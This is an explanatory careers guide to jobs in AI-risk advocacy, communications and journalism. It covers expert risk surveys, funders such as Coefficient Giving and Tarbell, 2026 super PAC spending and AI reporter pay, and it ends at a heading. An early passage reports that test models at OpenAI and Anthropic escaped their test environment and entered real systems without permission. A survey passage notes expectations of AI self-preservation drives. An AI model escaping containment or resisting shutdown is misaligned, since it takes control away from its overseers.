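# Careers in advocacy, communications and journalism about AI risk

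## What these jobs are and who offers them

Careers in advocacy, communications and journalism about AI risk are paid jobs that involve explaining the possible dangers of advanced artificial intelligence to the public and to the people who make decisions about it. The work includes lobbying legislators, organising protests, reporting news, answering press questions for a company or research group, and making videos and newsletters. Some people in the field want much stricter rules for AI companies. Others work for those companies, or for campaigns whose staff think heavy regulation would do more damage than the technology. The field is small and some of its best-known employers are new. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which funds reporters in newsrooms, started in 2022, and Leading the Future, the biggest political spending network in favour of light regulation, started in August 2025.

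### What AI risk means

AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes severe or irreversible harm through misuse, loss of human control or concentration of power. Misuse means deliberately using AI to cause harm, such as by carrying out a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Concentration of power means that a company, a government or a small group uses AI to gain power that nobody else can check.

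Bengio and colleagues, using evidence up to December 2025, judged that the AI systems of that time could not yet cause a loss of control. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed within about a week of each other that models they were testing had escaped the test environment and entered real computer systems without permission, as Huamani reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). These incidents fall well short of the definition of loss of control above, because both companies could still pause their tests, and did pause some.

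Experts disagree widely about how serious the risks from AI are. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so a minority gave far higher figures than the rest. Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an exercise from late 2025 in which 272 experts rated 24 risks. They gave 18 of them a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 under business as usual. But a catastrophe there could mean a financial loss of $100 billion, which someone could expect while putting the chance of extinction near zero.

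Experts also disagree more deeply about what sort of thing AI is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief. One group sees AI as a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own and can be switched off if it misbehaves. The other expects advanced systems to behave more like agents, with drives towards self-preservation and control. Safety researchers averaged 1.29 on a five-point scale of agreement that people can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, while academics averaged 2.93. Only about a tenth of the people Field wrote to replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single Cambridge fellowship, so the survey is a poor guide to how many people hold each view. The least worried respondents also knew the fewest safety concepts, which Field takes as a reason to communicate those concepts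 better. But the causation could run the other way, since people who find a subject implausible seldom read up on it.

### Advocacy, communications and journalism

These jobs use many of the same skills. They differ in what the worker owes, and to whom.

Advocates try to get particular people to make a particular decision, such as passing a bill or changing a company's policy, and are accountable to their supporters for getting that decision. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit that encourages people to do this work, quotes one expert in its guide *AI safety advocacy* as saying that advocates must be "laser focused on what specific action they want specific people to take".

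Communications staff put across their employer's message. *Ethics for an Evolving Profession*, from the American public relations body PRSA, requires members to be honest and accurate, to reveal whose interests they represent, and to put the best interests of the client or employer ahead of their own. A press officer who thinks the company is wrong can argue the point internally or resign, but cannot brief reporters against it.

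Journalists report news to the public and owe it accuracy and independence. In its *SPJ Code of Ethics* (2014), the Society of Professional Journalists tells reporters to deny donors favoured treatment, to seek a response from anyone they accuse of wrongdoing, and to label advocacy. Neither the society nor the Public Relations Society of America (PRSA) can do much to enforce its code. The society notes that the US constitution rules out legal enforcement, and PRSA concedes that its powers are limited.

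Suppose an AI company quietly drops a promise from its safety policy. A reporter finds the old text, asks the company why it changed, and prints the answer even if it makes the story duller. The company's communications manager drafts that answer. An advocate takes both versions of the policy to a legislator's aide and asks for a clause making such promises binding. All three can be honest, and a reader may still have trouble telling their work apart.

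The same donors often fund more than one of advocacy, communications and journalism, which makes the three harder to tell apart. In autumn 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI had sent legal threats to nonprofits critical of it. According to Tani's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (2025), OpenAI complained to NBC about who had paid the reporter, and NBC added a disclosure. The money came from Tarbell, whose funders include the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk and that featured in the story.

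Coefficient Giving, the foundation called Open Philanthropy until 2025, backs Tarbell too. Under its old name, it played a large part in creating the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid for fellows working on AI in Democratic Senate offices. Coefficient Giving's director of communications, Naina Bajekal, is a former executive editor of *Time*, which has had four Tarbell fellows. Tarbell says it never directs coverage, and Coefficient Giving says it has no part in coverage decisions.

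Industry funding also overlaps. OpenAI employs its own press and lobbying staff, and its president, Greg Brockman, is among the largest donors to Leading the Future.

### Who the employers are

Six kinds of employer offer most of this work. Weeks vary a great deal with the news and the legislative calendar, so the last column below gives an example week for each job rather than an average.

| Employer | Examples | A typical job title | What one week might produce |
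|---|---|---|---|
| Newsrooms | *Time*, Bloomberg, The Verge | AI reporter | A short news story, and interviews for a longer investigation |
| Campaign groups | Encode AI, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Leading the Future | Government affairs lead | Meetings with legislators' staff, and a two-page brief on an amendment |
| Research nonprofits | Center for AI Safety, The Midas Project | Communications manager | A plain-language summary of a new study, and replies to journalists who ask about it |
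| AI companies | OpenAI, Anthropic | Policy communications manager | An announcement about a new model, with prepared answers for the press |
| Foundations | Coefficient Giving | Communications officer | A statement for a reporter, and an edited article explaining a grant |
| Self-employment | Newsletters, video channels, podcasts | Newsletter writer | One long issue on the week's AI news |

The boundaries between these employers are loose. US tax law limits how much lobbying a charity may do, so a research nonprofit may keep its campaigning in a sister organisation, as the Center for AI Safety does with its Action Fund. Newsletters are also hard to classify, because they look much the same to subscribers whoever employs the writer. 80,000 Hours recommends several, including Zvi Mowshowitz's *Don't Worry About the Vase*, *Hyperdimensional* by the former White House adviser Dean Ball, and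 *Import AI* by Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic.

### Effective altruists and accelerationists

Arguments about this work often turn into arguments about effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with money and careers. Its early members concentrated on global poverty, but many later came to rank AI risk among the world's most important problems. Many funders and staff in AI safety have ties to the movement. Its critics say that a single network of donors is placing sympathetic people in newsrooms and government offices. Its defenders say that these donors are philanthropists paying for work on a neglected danger.

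Accelerationists want AI developed quickly and with little regulation. They argue that delay also harms people, because it holds back medical and economic gains and lets China take the lead. Leading the Future says its mission is to fight policies that hold back innovation, keep AI's benefits from reaching people or "enable China to gain global AI superiority" (quoted in Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026). It argues for one national set of standards. Many accelerationists regard some of the worst scenarios as science fiction and think private companies already balance safety against speed reasonably well.

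A difficulty that Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma" underlies the quarrel. Governments that act early may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. Two people could agree on every probability and still disagree about which mistake is worse.

The labels fit badly, and people often use "accelerationist", like its opposite "doomer", as an insult. When Congress considered a ban on state AI laws in 2025, the opposition that defeated it included child-safety campaigners, artists and state officials as well as AI safety groups. Staff also may not share their employer's position. In July 2026, more than 1,100 people at leading AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a petition asking the US government to support a way to "deliberately pace" AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

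### Why the work grew in 2025 and 2026

AI became an election issue, which brought in money for advertisements and the people who make them. Super PACs, US committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates, spent $79 million on AI-related campaigning across 68 congressional seats in the 2026 cycle (Stan, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). The two main networks were Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws, and Public First, which wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

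The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

Candidates and parties also bought their own AI advertisements. *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (Curi, 2026) reports a $4 million purchase aimed at swing House seats. *The AI Election* (Tech Oversight, 2026) has the widest count. It lists 136 federal and gubernatorial races with advertisements on holding technology companies to account, compared with two such advertisements by Democrats and their allies from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight is a campaign group and its report urges Democrats to press the issue, so the count is also an example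 of advocacy.

The most common theme Tech Oversight found tied technology companies and data centres to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington, so it would be a mistake to read all this as public alarm about loss of control. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) likewise credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats win. People hired to talk to voters about extinction will often find that voters are more worried about their electricity bills.

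State legislatures created steadier demand. California and New York enacted laws on the most advanced AI models in late 2025, and Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) describes as modelled on the other two. All three cover transparency, safety plans and incident reporting, and Illinois also requires independent audits. President Trump had tried to deter such laws in December 2025 with an executive order that set up a task force to challenge them, but state legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than the year before, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Support extended beyond the left. The free-market American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point".

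Each bill creates work for people on every side of it. According to 80,000 Hours, advocacy groups co-sponsored California's SB 53 before it became law, and AI developers fought over its definitions until the final hours. Reporters had to follow the negotiations. Once such a law passes, companies need staff who can explain publicly how they comply.

Public resignations gave journalists stories about named people. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) noted that he gave no specific reason for leaving. The same week Zoë Hitzig announced her departure from OpenAI in a *New York Times* essay, according to ABC15's *AI safety shake-up*. In September Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both companies, resigned from Anthropic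 and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Huamani reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

80,000 Hours warns that the job market is still relatively small and that applicants without relevant experience may find it hard to get full-time work. It also describes advocacy groups that are hiring or just starting up, and says that some struggle to find good candidates.

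## Where the money comes from and how secure it is

Advocacy groups, research nonprofits and journalism fellowships sell very little, so donors pay most of their wages, and most of that money comes from a few donors. Anyone weighing a job offer from one of them has good reason to ask who funds it, when the current grants run out and who else might fund it.

### From a donor to a salary

In September 2026 Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped build Skype, gave the Tarbell Center $807,000. Manifund, which runs a website where donors can fund projects directly, lists the grant on the *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* page of Trace, its public database of AI safety grants.

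Tallinn gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants for its donors to pay. According to the timetable in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), applications for the fund's main 2026 round closed on 22 April, twelve part-time evaluators assessed them, and the fund published its recommendations on 30 September. Applicants had to keep paying their staff for those five months without knowing whether they would be funded. Some could receive a "Speculation Grant" in the meantime, a quicker award that any of about 40 people can approve from a personal budget of $400,000 to $500,000.

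Tarbell's grant was for general support, so it can go towards any salary. A grant for a specific project pays only for that project, and the people who work on it may lose their jobs when it ends, even if the employer is doing well.

Even a published recommendation does not guarantee payment. In October 2026 the fund withdrew one for John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, because it objected to his public statements, and the donors did not pay the rest. Ethan Ashkie, chief executive of the company that runs the process, had already conceded that the round caused confusion and delay, and that some applications the evaluators wanted to fund did not proceed. The company also says it does not want to recommend money for work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI, so a group that campaigns loudly has to guess whether its work would be ruled out.

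### The main funders

Coefficient Giving is the largest funder in the field. Manifund puts its 2025 giving on AI safety at $409 million, against $60 million for the next largest funder, Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises wealthy donors. Most of Coefficient's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a cofounder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient usually finds recipients through its own research, but it takes applications for some kinds of work, including media projects, and aims to decide within three months.

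The Survival and Flourishing Fund used to distribute only Tallinn's money. Moskovitz joined him in 2026, and in that year's main round the fund recommended $63.13 million for 114 organisations, with $34.10 million from Tallinn and $29.03 million from Moskovitz. The fund's published grant list shows that the two men split some grants and Tallinn paid for others alone. An employer with money from both Coefficient and the fund may therefore have fewer independent backers than its website suggests.

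The Future of Life Institute also gives grants. It made eight in 2025, worth $7.08 million in total. Its only open programme in autumn 2026 paid people who make videos and other content about AI safety.

The Long-Term Future Fund used to be an obvious place for individuals and new projects to apply. It gave $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024, then $1.2 million in 2025, and closed in August 2026. Its departing managers gave institutional friction as part of the reason, including over grants to individuals and for work close to policy. The Transformative AI Fund, which replaced it, started with about $0.9 million. People who want to switch careers can also apply to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that took over Coefficient's career grants in September 2026. Its grants for people moving into full-time AI safety work generally range from $20,000 to $200,000.

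Manifund spreads decisions more widely by giving budgets to "regrantors", people who know the field and choose projects on their own. According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, 22 of them have made 331 grants worth $5.1 million, including $60,000 for a fellowship for AI bloggers. The average grant is about $15,000, enough for someone to try a job for a few months. A first grant can also attract others. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* gives the example of Timaeus, a research group that started with $143,000 in 2023 and later merged into an organisation that won $160 million from Coefficient. Manifund chose this example as a success while it was raising money.

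Small donors matter less for payroll than for independence. In June 2026 people gave Tarbell sums as small as $50 through Manifund's website.

Commercial newsrooms pay their staff reporters mostly from subscriptions and advertising, so these reporters are less exposed to a foundation changing its priorities and more exposed to a bad year for the whole business.

### When one funder pays for nearly everything

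By autumn 2026 Tarbell had received $25,993,457 from 11 funders, according to Manifund. Coefficient Giving gave $23,100,930, or 89%. Tallinn gave 8%, and a fund that supports the effective altruism movement gave 2%. The Future of Life Institute gave $150,000. The other seven gave $39,193 in total, so the figure of 11 makes the funding look much broader than it is.

Economists can measure how diversified an organisation's funding is by squaring each funder's share of the total, adding the squares, and dividing one by the result. A single funder would score 1, and eleven equal funders would score 11. Tarbell scores about 1.25, so it is barely more diversified than an organisation with one donor.

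Tarbell has 12 staff. If each costs $120,000 a year including taxes and benefits, a round number for illustration rather than Tarbell's own figure, payroll is $1.44 million a year. Funders other than Coefficient have given $2.89 million since 2022, or roughly $580,000 a year. That would pay for four or five of the 12 staff and leave nothing for the reporters Tarbell exists to support. Tallinn's latest grant would cover the full payroll for less than seven months.

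Staff would probably have some warning, because large grants often run for several years and Tarbell may hold reserves that do not appear in a list of past grants. Trace can also miss private gifts and earned income, and Manifund warns that its totals for funders that do not report their donations are best guesses. Someone with a job offer would find it useful to ask how many months of spending the employer has in the bank and when its biggest grant ends.

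Tarbell is an extreme case, but other employers have also relied on Coefficient. Epoch AI, a research group that publishes data on AI progress, lists four Coefficient grants between June 2022 and April 2024, totaling about $13.2 million. Most other gifts visible in Epoch AI's *Support us* are between $80,000 and $600,000. BlueDot has a broader funding base. Its chief executive says it has raised $71 million, and Coefficient's main grant to it was $25.6 million.

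Marcus Abramovitch, a Manifund regrantor who gave Tarbell $7,500, criticised groups for "trying very hard" to raise money from anyone other than Coefficient, and called the result a kind of tragedy of the commons. He has a point, because a group with a large backer that also courts smaller donors may be taking money from groups that the large backer will not fund. But his argument is about what is best for the field, and an employee whose salary depends on one foundation's next grant might reasonably want their employer to diversify its funding.

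### What happened when the money ran out

The Center for AI Policy lobbied the US Congress for strong AI safety laws, including a licensing system for the most advanced AI. Over two years its staff held 406 meetings with congressional aides. In 2025 its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote in a published appeal that the group's traditional donors would no longer fund it and that it would have to shut down unless new money arrived within 30 days.

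The Center for AI Policy announced in its newsletter, *AI Policy Weekly #77*, that it was closing for lack of funding, though it said new donations might revive it. Staff spent their last normal week finishing projects, including Claudia Wilson's estimate of what the group's model law would cost. The group's ten people expected to have to look for work in other fields.

Green-Lowe had argued that closing would damage relationships with Congress and make things harder for later advocates. Some of that damage was probably unavoidable. An aide who trusts a lobbyist will often still take their calls after the lobbyist changes employers, but the relationship is lost if the lobbyist leaves the field.

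People who knew the group disagree about why donors stayed away. One explanation is that the group made mistakes. It hired too fast, put some people in jobs that did not suit them, and lost two members of its founding team early. The other is that donors hold lobbying to a higher standard than research, because a clumsy lobbyist can turn a political party against the whole subject, while a weak research paper mostly wastes money. Both could be true, and one closure is not enough evidence to tell how much each mattered. Either way, the staff had about a month between a public warning and the end of normal work.

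The timing was also unlucky. The money that followed Leading the Future's launch that August made AI one of the better-funded subjects in American politics, but for legal reasons very little of it went to charities as ordinary grants.

### How legal form shapes a job

US law sets different rules for the three main kinds of organisation that pay people to influence AI policy.

| Type of organisation | May staff lobby for a bill? | May staff urge people to vote for a candidate? | Are gifts tax-deductible? | Must it name its donors publicly? |
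|---|---|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3) charity | Within limits | No | Yes | No |
| 501(c)(4) advocacy group | Without limit | Yes, if elections are not its main activity | No | Usually not |
| Super PAC | Not its purpose | Yes, without coordinating with the candidate | No | Yes |

The first two names come from sections of the US tax code. Staff at a 501(c)(3) may publish research and explain a risk to legislators as much as they like, but time spent asking a legislator to support or oppose a particular bill counts as lobbying. Many charities choose to have their lobbying limited by a fixed formula. Under it, a charity that spends $2 million a year may put up to $250,000 into lobbying, and at most a quarter of that into urging the public to contact legislators. The allowance grows more slowly than the budget and stops at $1 million.

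The sister organisation that does a charity's harder campaigning is usually a 501(c)(4). The two often share an office and some staff, who record their hours so that each organisation pays for its own work. A policy analyst might spend four days a week writing about AI safety tests for the charity and the fifth day asking Senate aides to put those tests in a bill. The sister organisation would pay for the fifth day.

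The 501(c)(4) half is usually harder to fund. Its donors get no tax deduction, and many foundations, donor-advised funds and company gift-matching schemes cannot or will not give to it. Two people with similar jobs in the same office can have quite different job security if only one is paid by the 501(c)(4).

The ban on coordinating with candidates affects whom super PACs can hire. If someone uses inside knowledge of a candidate's plans to shape a super PAC's advertisement within 120 days of leaving the campaign, the advertisement can count as an illegal contribution. Campaign staff who want to move to a super PAC often need to wait or work on other races first.

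A 501(c)(4) can also give money to super PACs, which then report the 501(c)(4) as the donor. Public First's parent group, Public First Action, works this way, funding one super PAC for Democrats, one for Republicans and one for both. At the end of June, Axios reported that Public First Action said it had raised $80 million (*AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Its only publicly known donor is Anthropic, which gave $20 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) noted that Anthropic barred the money from going towards elections.

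Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* used that condition to work out that undisclosed donors had supplied at least $5.5 million. Later filings show that Public First Action had passed about $23 million to its Democratic and Republican super PACs by 30 September 2026. If it kept to Anthropic's condition, all of that came from people or organisations whose names are not public. People who take jobs in the network may not be able to find out who pays them.

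The industry side has the same arrangement. Leading the Future has its own Democratic and Republican super PACs, another committee that backs supporters of data centres, and a 501(c)(4), Build American AI, that does not have to name its donors.

### The 2026 election money

Most spending that super PACs report is independent expenditure, meaning it supports or opposes a candidate without the candidate's involvement. The figures below for Leading the Future come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of the writer Molly White's spending tracker. Those for the two main pro-safety committees come from Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* and *Defending Our Values PAC*, which give totals as of 1 December 2026.

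| Network or committee | Position | Independent expenditures | Largest sources of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future and affiliates | Light regulation | $37.6 million | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million together |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Stronger safeguards, Democratic | $18.5 million | Public First Action, $15.4 million |
| Defending Our Values PAC | Stronger safeguards, Republican | $7.9 million | Public First Action, $7.9 million |

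On these figures, Leading the Future spent about $11 million more than its main rivals, though smaller groups narrowed the gap. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported in mid-October that one committee, Guardrails Alliance, had spent $1.2 million and that another, Tomorrow Together, had announced $4 million. Public First had also just given another $3 million to a super PAC that backed Scott Wiener, a longtime supporter of AI safety laws. Including all of these sums would bring the pro-safety total to around $35 million.

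Other totals are higher because they measure different things. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and to groups that hide their donors. That total includes unspent money and money that was never meant for elections. The centre, which campaigns for tighter rules on political money, also treats Anthropic and OpenAI as parts of one industry effort. Supporters of Public First would object because they see Anthropic's money as a counterweight to the rest of the industry. Their critics reply that Anthropic is pushing for rules that would suit its own business.

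AI is still a small part of American election spending. All super PACs together made $2.72 billion in independent expenditures in the 2024 cycle, according to the Federal Election Commission (2025). The $79 million that Stan reported for AI super PACs in 2026 is about 3% of that, although only 2024 was a presidential election year.

Relatively little of this money pays for long-term jobs. Super PACs hire a few senior people, often with long political experience. Two former members of Congress, Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, lead Public First's party committees, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. Leading the Future shares a strategist with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Most of the spending goes to outside firms that make and place advertisements, send letters and texts, or run polls. In a typical entry in Citation Needed's *Recent expenditures*, Leading the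 Future's Republican arm spent $252,901 in July on advertising placement and text messages supporting Kevin Hern, a Senate candidate in Oklahoma. Public First's Republican arm also backed Hern, so both sides paid firms to support the same candidate.

The work also comes in bursts. The two big networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, and Sledge calculated that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. More than four-fifths of the Jobs and Democracy PAC's spending supported Alex Bores in the New York primary, which ended in June, so someone hired for that race could have been out of work by July.

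Donors can also leave quickly. Hashim and Irwin reported that Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million gift to Leading the Future after OpenAI staff objected, and that the network received no new donations between July and September. The Brockmans, Andreessen and Horowitz had supplied 93% of the $80.8 million it raised. Leading the Future depends on three households much as Tarbell depends on one foundation, and either can lose most of its income through a decision its staff have no part in.

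After the election, Leading the Future still had just over $20 million. The two main pro-safety committees had only $1.3 million between them at the end of September, so their staff depend on Public First Action for further funding.

### Forecasts of new money

Many people in AI safety expect far more money soon. *We're building grantmaking.ai* predicts that billions of dollars will flow into the field, some of it from employees of AI companies, and that there will be too few people to decide how to spend it. Its writers had an interest in this forecast because they were launching a database to help donors choose. But estimates that Manifund gathered from 13 funders also suggest growth, from about $570 million given in 2025 to $1.85 billion expected in 2026. These totals are rough because some money is counted twice when funders give to each other, and because Coefficient's $1 billion for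 2026 covers other catastrophic risks as well as AI.

The same estimates suggest that the field is becoming less dependent on Coefficient, whose share of the total falls from 72% to 54%. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, accounts for much of the change. Manifund expects the foundation to give $250 million in 2026, but by November the foundation had not published a list of its AI safety grants, and groups had no way to apply.

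It is unclear how much of this will reach campaigners and reporters. Coefficient said that in 2025 it committed $351 million to technical safety research, security, and field-building, and only part of the field-building category covers media or advocacy. Small grants are also hard to get. When grantmaking.ai gave away its first $1 million in summer 2026, it funded 33 of the 581 projects that applied.

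Money from AI fortunes creates a possible conflict of interest for people whose job is to criticise AI companies, because anyone who gets rich from AI shares has a stake in how governments regulate AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and five of his employees gave Public First's committees $3.15 million. Funders have dealt with this in different ways. Coefficient said in October 2026 that when it invests in AI companies it will by default donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in the policies it funds. The Astralis Foundation, which expects to give about $100 million in 2026, takes no money from major AI companies or their employees.

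## Reporting jobs on AI and the fellowships that pay for them

A journalist who wants to cover AI can take a staff job at a newsroom, or win a fellowship or grant from a nonprofit. Staff jobs usually pay more and have no fixed end date, but the best-known newsrooms ask for around five years' experience. The Tarbell Center's fellowship is open to people who have never worked in a newsroom.

### What an AI reporter does

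Much of the job is getting people inside AI companies to talk. In June 2026 *The New York Times* advertised for a reporter in San Francisco to cover only OpenAI and Anthropic. The reporter would break news, write profiles and analysis, work on longer investigations and sometimes lead live coverage, according to the advertisement reprinted in *NY Times seeks a reporter to cover artificial intelligence* (Roush, 2026). In *AI Reporter*, an advertisement for a similar job, *The Wall Street Journal* asks for sources at every level of the main AI companies and for someone keen to get inside their "town halls, memos and turning points".

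Employees can lose a lot by talking to reporters. In 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements under which they could lose their shares if they criticised the company. *The case for journalism on AI* (2025), an essay by a Tarbell employee, cites the story as an example of reporting that changed a company's behaviour, because OpenAI soon dropped the terms.

Reporters also work from documents. Lawsuits can bring out material that a company wouldn't release on its own. Elon Musk's case against OpenAI, for example, put the founders' private emails into court files. Reporters must also read technical papers well enough to notice when an experiment doesn't support the claim in the press release.

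Others on the beat mostly cover policy. The Tarbell essay credits Euractiv, which reports on EU politics, with detailed coverage of the EU's AI Act negotiations that may have helped keep general-purpose models within the law's scope. That influence is hard to prove, since many lobbyists were pushing for the same result. Shakeel Hashim, who writes the AI newsletter Transformer and was then Tarbell's grants director, described a more combative example in *Shakeel Hashim on AI Journalism* (Filan, 2025). He and the journalist Garrison Lovely had examined opponents' claims about SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, and Hashim considered those claims very misleading.

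Hashim also said that most journalists doubted that anyone would soon build AI able to do almost everything a person can. He thought the doubt was reasonable because technology companies have often overpromised. But he wanted more reporters to work out what would follow for the economy or politics if the companies turned out to be right. Some job advertisements suggest that editors have since moved in that direction. *The Wall Street Journal* describes the beat as "the high-stakes race to build superintelligence".

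### Finding a staff job, and what it pays

Newsrooms advertise these jobs openly, and the application is much like any other in journalism. *The New York Times* asked for a CV, a cover letter and links to five to seven published articles, and required at least five years of beat reporting (regular coverage of one subject). *The Wall Street Journal* also asks for five years in journalism, preferably including three covering technology. Roush's *Variety seeks an AI reporter* (2026) describes a job centred on AI in the entertainment business that asks for less experience, two to four years.

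Pay is good by the standards of journalism. The table below adds figures from Business Insider's *Tech reporter, AI* (2026), Fortune's *AI Reporter* and USA Today's *Artificial Intelligence Reporter*.

| Newsroom | Location | What the reporter covers | Advertised annual pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The New York Times* | San Francisco | OpenAI and Anthropic | $124,980 to $190,000 |
| *The Wall Street Journal* | San Francisco | The leading AI companies | $140,000 to $175,000 |
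| Business Insider | San Francisco | AI companies, startups and investors | $120,000 to $160,000 |
| *Fortune* | New York | AI companies and AI's effects on business | $100,000 to $140,000 |
| *USA Today* | Remote, US | The AI industry | $76,464 |

The careers site CareerShift cites a US Bureau of Labor Statistics median of $60,280 for all news analysts, reporters and journalists in May 2024. Even the bottom of the *Fortune* range is about two-thirds higher. But national newsrooms in two of America's most expensive cities posted most of these advertisements, and the ranges don't show what a new hire usually earns. A reporter covering AI for a regional paper would probably earn much less.

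Tarbell pays for the *USA Today* job, unlike the other four, and it lasts 12 months. In *Artificial Intelligence Reporter Grant Funded Role* (2026), USA Today asks for someone who can handle a high volume of daily stories as well as longer pieces. The job pays less than the others and comes with no promise of a job in the second year.

There are few jobs on this beat. In early 2025 Hashim informally estimated that only about 20 journalists in the world covered AI full-time and roughly 100 covered it part-time, though these figures are now out of date. He blamed the small numbers on the news business's poor finances more than on any lack of interest. The AI reporters he spoke to had far more stories than they had time to write.

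The requirements also make it hard to start. *The Wall Street Journal* wants candidates who already have sources inside the AI companies, and people usually get those sources by covering the companies for another outlet.

### How the Tarbell Fellowship works

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism funds a one-year fellowship that places people in newsrooms as AI reporters after a summer of training. Most of the money comes from Coefficient Giving. The center's *Fellowship* gives the timetable for the 2027-28 cohort.

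1. Applications opened on 28 September 2026 and closed on 22 November.
2. Candidates take a work test in December or January.
3. Tarbell interviews candidates in January and February.
4. Newsrooms hold their own interviews in February and March, and Tarbell settles the list of fellows in late March.
5. Fellows take a remote course in AI and journalism from 7 June to 6 August 2027, with guest lectures and graded assignments.
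6. They meet for a week of workshops and talks, provisionally from 16 to 20 August. Tarbell covers travel and accommodation.
7. They work as reporters in a newsroom from September 2027 to May 2028, and may be able to stay for another year.

Tarbell describes steps 5 and 6 as a three-month programme, although the course itself takes nine weeks. The programme is full-time, whereas in 2024 Tarbell planned about ten hours a week of online training that people could fit around a job. Successful applicants now have to leave their job or studies by early June, more than six months after the application deadline. They spend about four of those months waiting to hear whether they have a place.

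Newsrooms also interview the candidates, so an applicant who impresses Tarbell still has to convince an editor. For its 2026 cohort, Tarbell advertised for quick, clear writers with a deep interest in AI who would keep emailing potential sources after repeated rejections. It listed machine learning research and AI governance as useful backgrounds, so a researcher who writes well is a plausible candidate.

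The Tarbell fellowship mainly suits people who can already work in the US, the UK or Hong Kong, because Tarbell says that it rarely sponsors visas and needs the newsroom's agreement when it does. The partner newsrooms are in Hong Kong, London, Los Angeles, New York, San Francisco, Seattle and Washington.

Previous hosts include *Time*, CBS News, *MIT Technology Review* and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British nonprofit newsroom. When Tarbell advertised the 2025 fellowship, it also listed much smaller hosts, such as the newsletters Platformer, ChinaTalk and Understanding AI. A small publication may give a fellow more freedom and more attention from the editor, but it may be unable to pay them a salary when the grant ends.

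### How the fellowship's pay has risen

Tarbell's 2025 fellowship offered up to $50,000. Roush's *Tarbell program for AI reporting seeks applicants* (2026) lists the rates for the following cohort, including a separate, higher rate for senior fellows.

| Cohort | Fellows | Senior fellows | Experience required of senior fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025-26 | Up to $50,000 | None advertised | None advertised |
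| 2026-27 | $60,000 to $80,000 | $90,000 to $110,000 | 5 years in journalism or AI |
| 2027-28 | $75,000 to $120,000 | $115,000 to $135,000 | 7 years of professional experience |

The lowest rate for 2027-28 is 50% higher than the highest rate two years earlier, but the earlier $50,000 covered only the nine months in a newsroom. At the same monthly rate, a full year would pay about $67,000. Applicants can compare offers more accurately if they check which months the money covers.

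Part of the increase comes from recruiting more experienced journalists. The 2025 call was for early-career journalists, and the next one added mid-career journalists. In 2027-28 an ordinary fellow's pay depends on experience and the local cost of living, so a recent graduate in a cheaper city will probably earn close to $75,000.

Tarbell now requires senior fellows to have seven years' experience instead of five. Someone with six years can therefore only be an ordinary fellow in 2027-28, but can earn up to $120,000, more than the $110,000 maximum for senior fellows in 2026-27. Top rates for senior fellows now overlap with the bottom of the pay range at *The New York Times*. Tarbell probably has to pay that much to attract people who could get a staff job instead.

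Tarbell also changed its description of its ideal applicant. In 2025 it wanted people "concerned about the potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence". For the next cohort it wanted people "thinking deeply about the implications of transformative artificial intelligence", which also fits someone who thinks the risks are exaggerated.

### The odds of getting in, and what fellows do next

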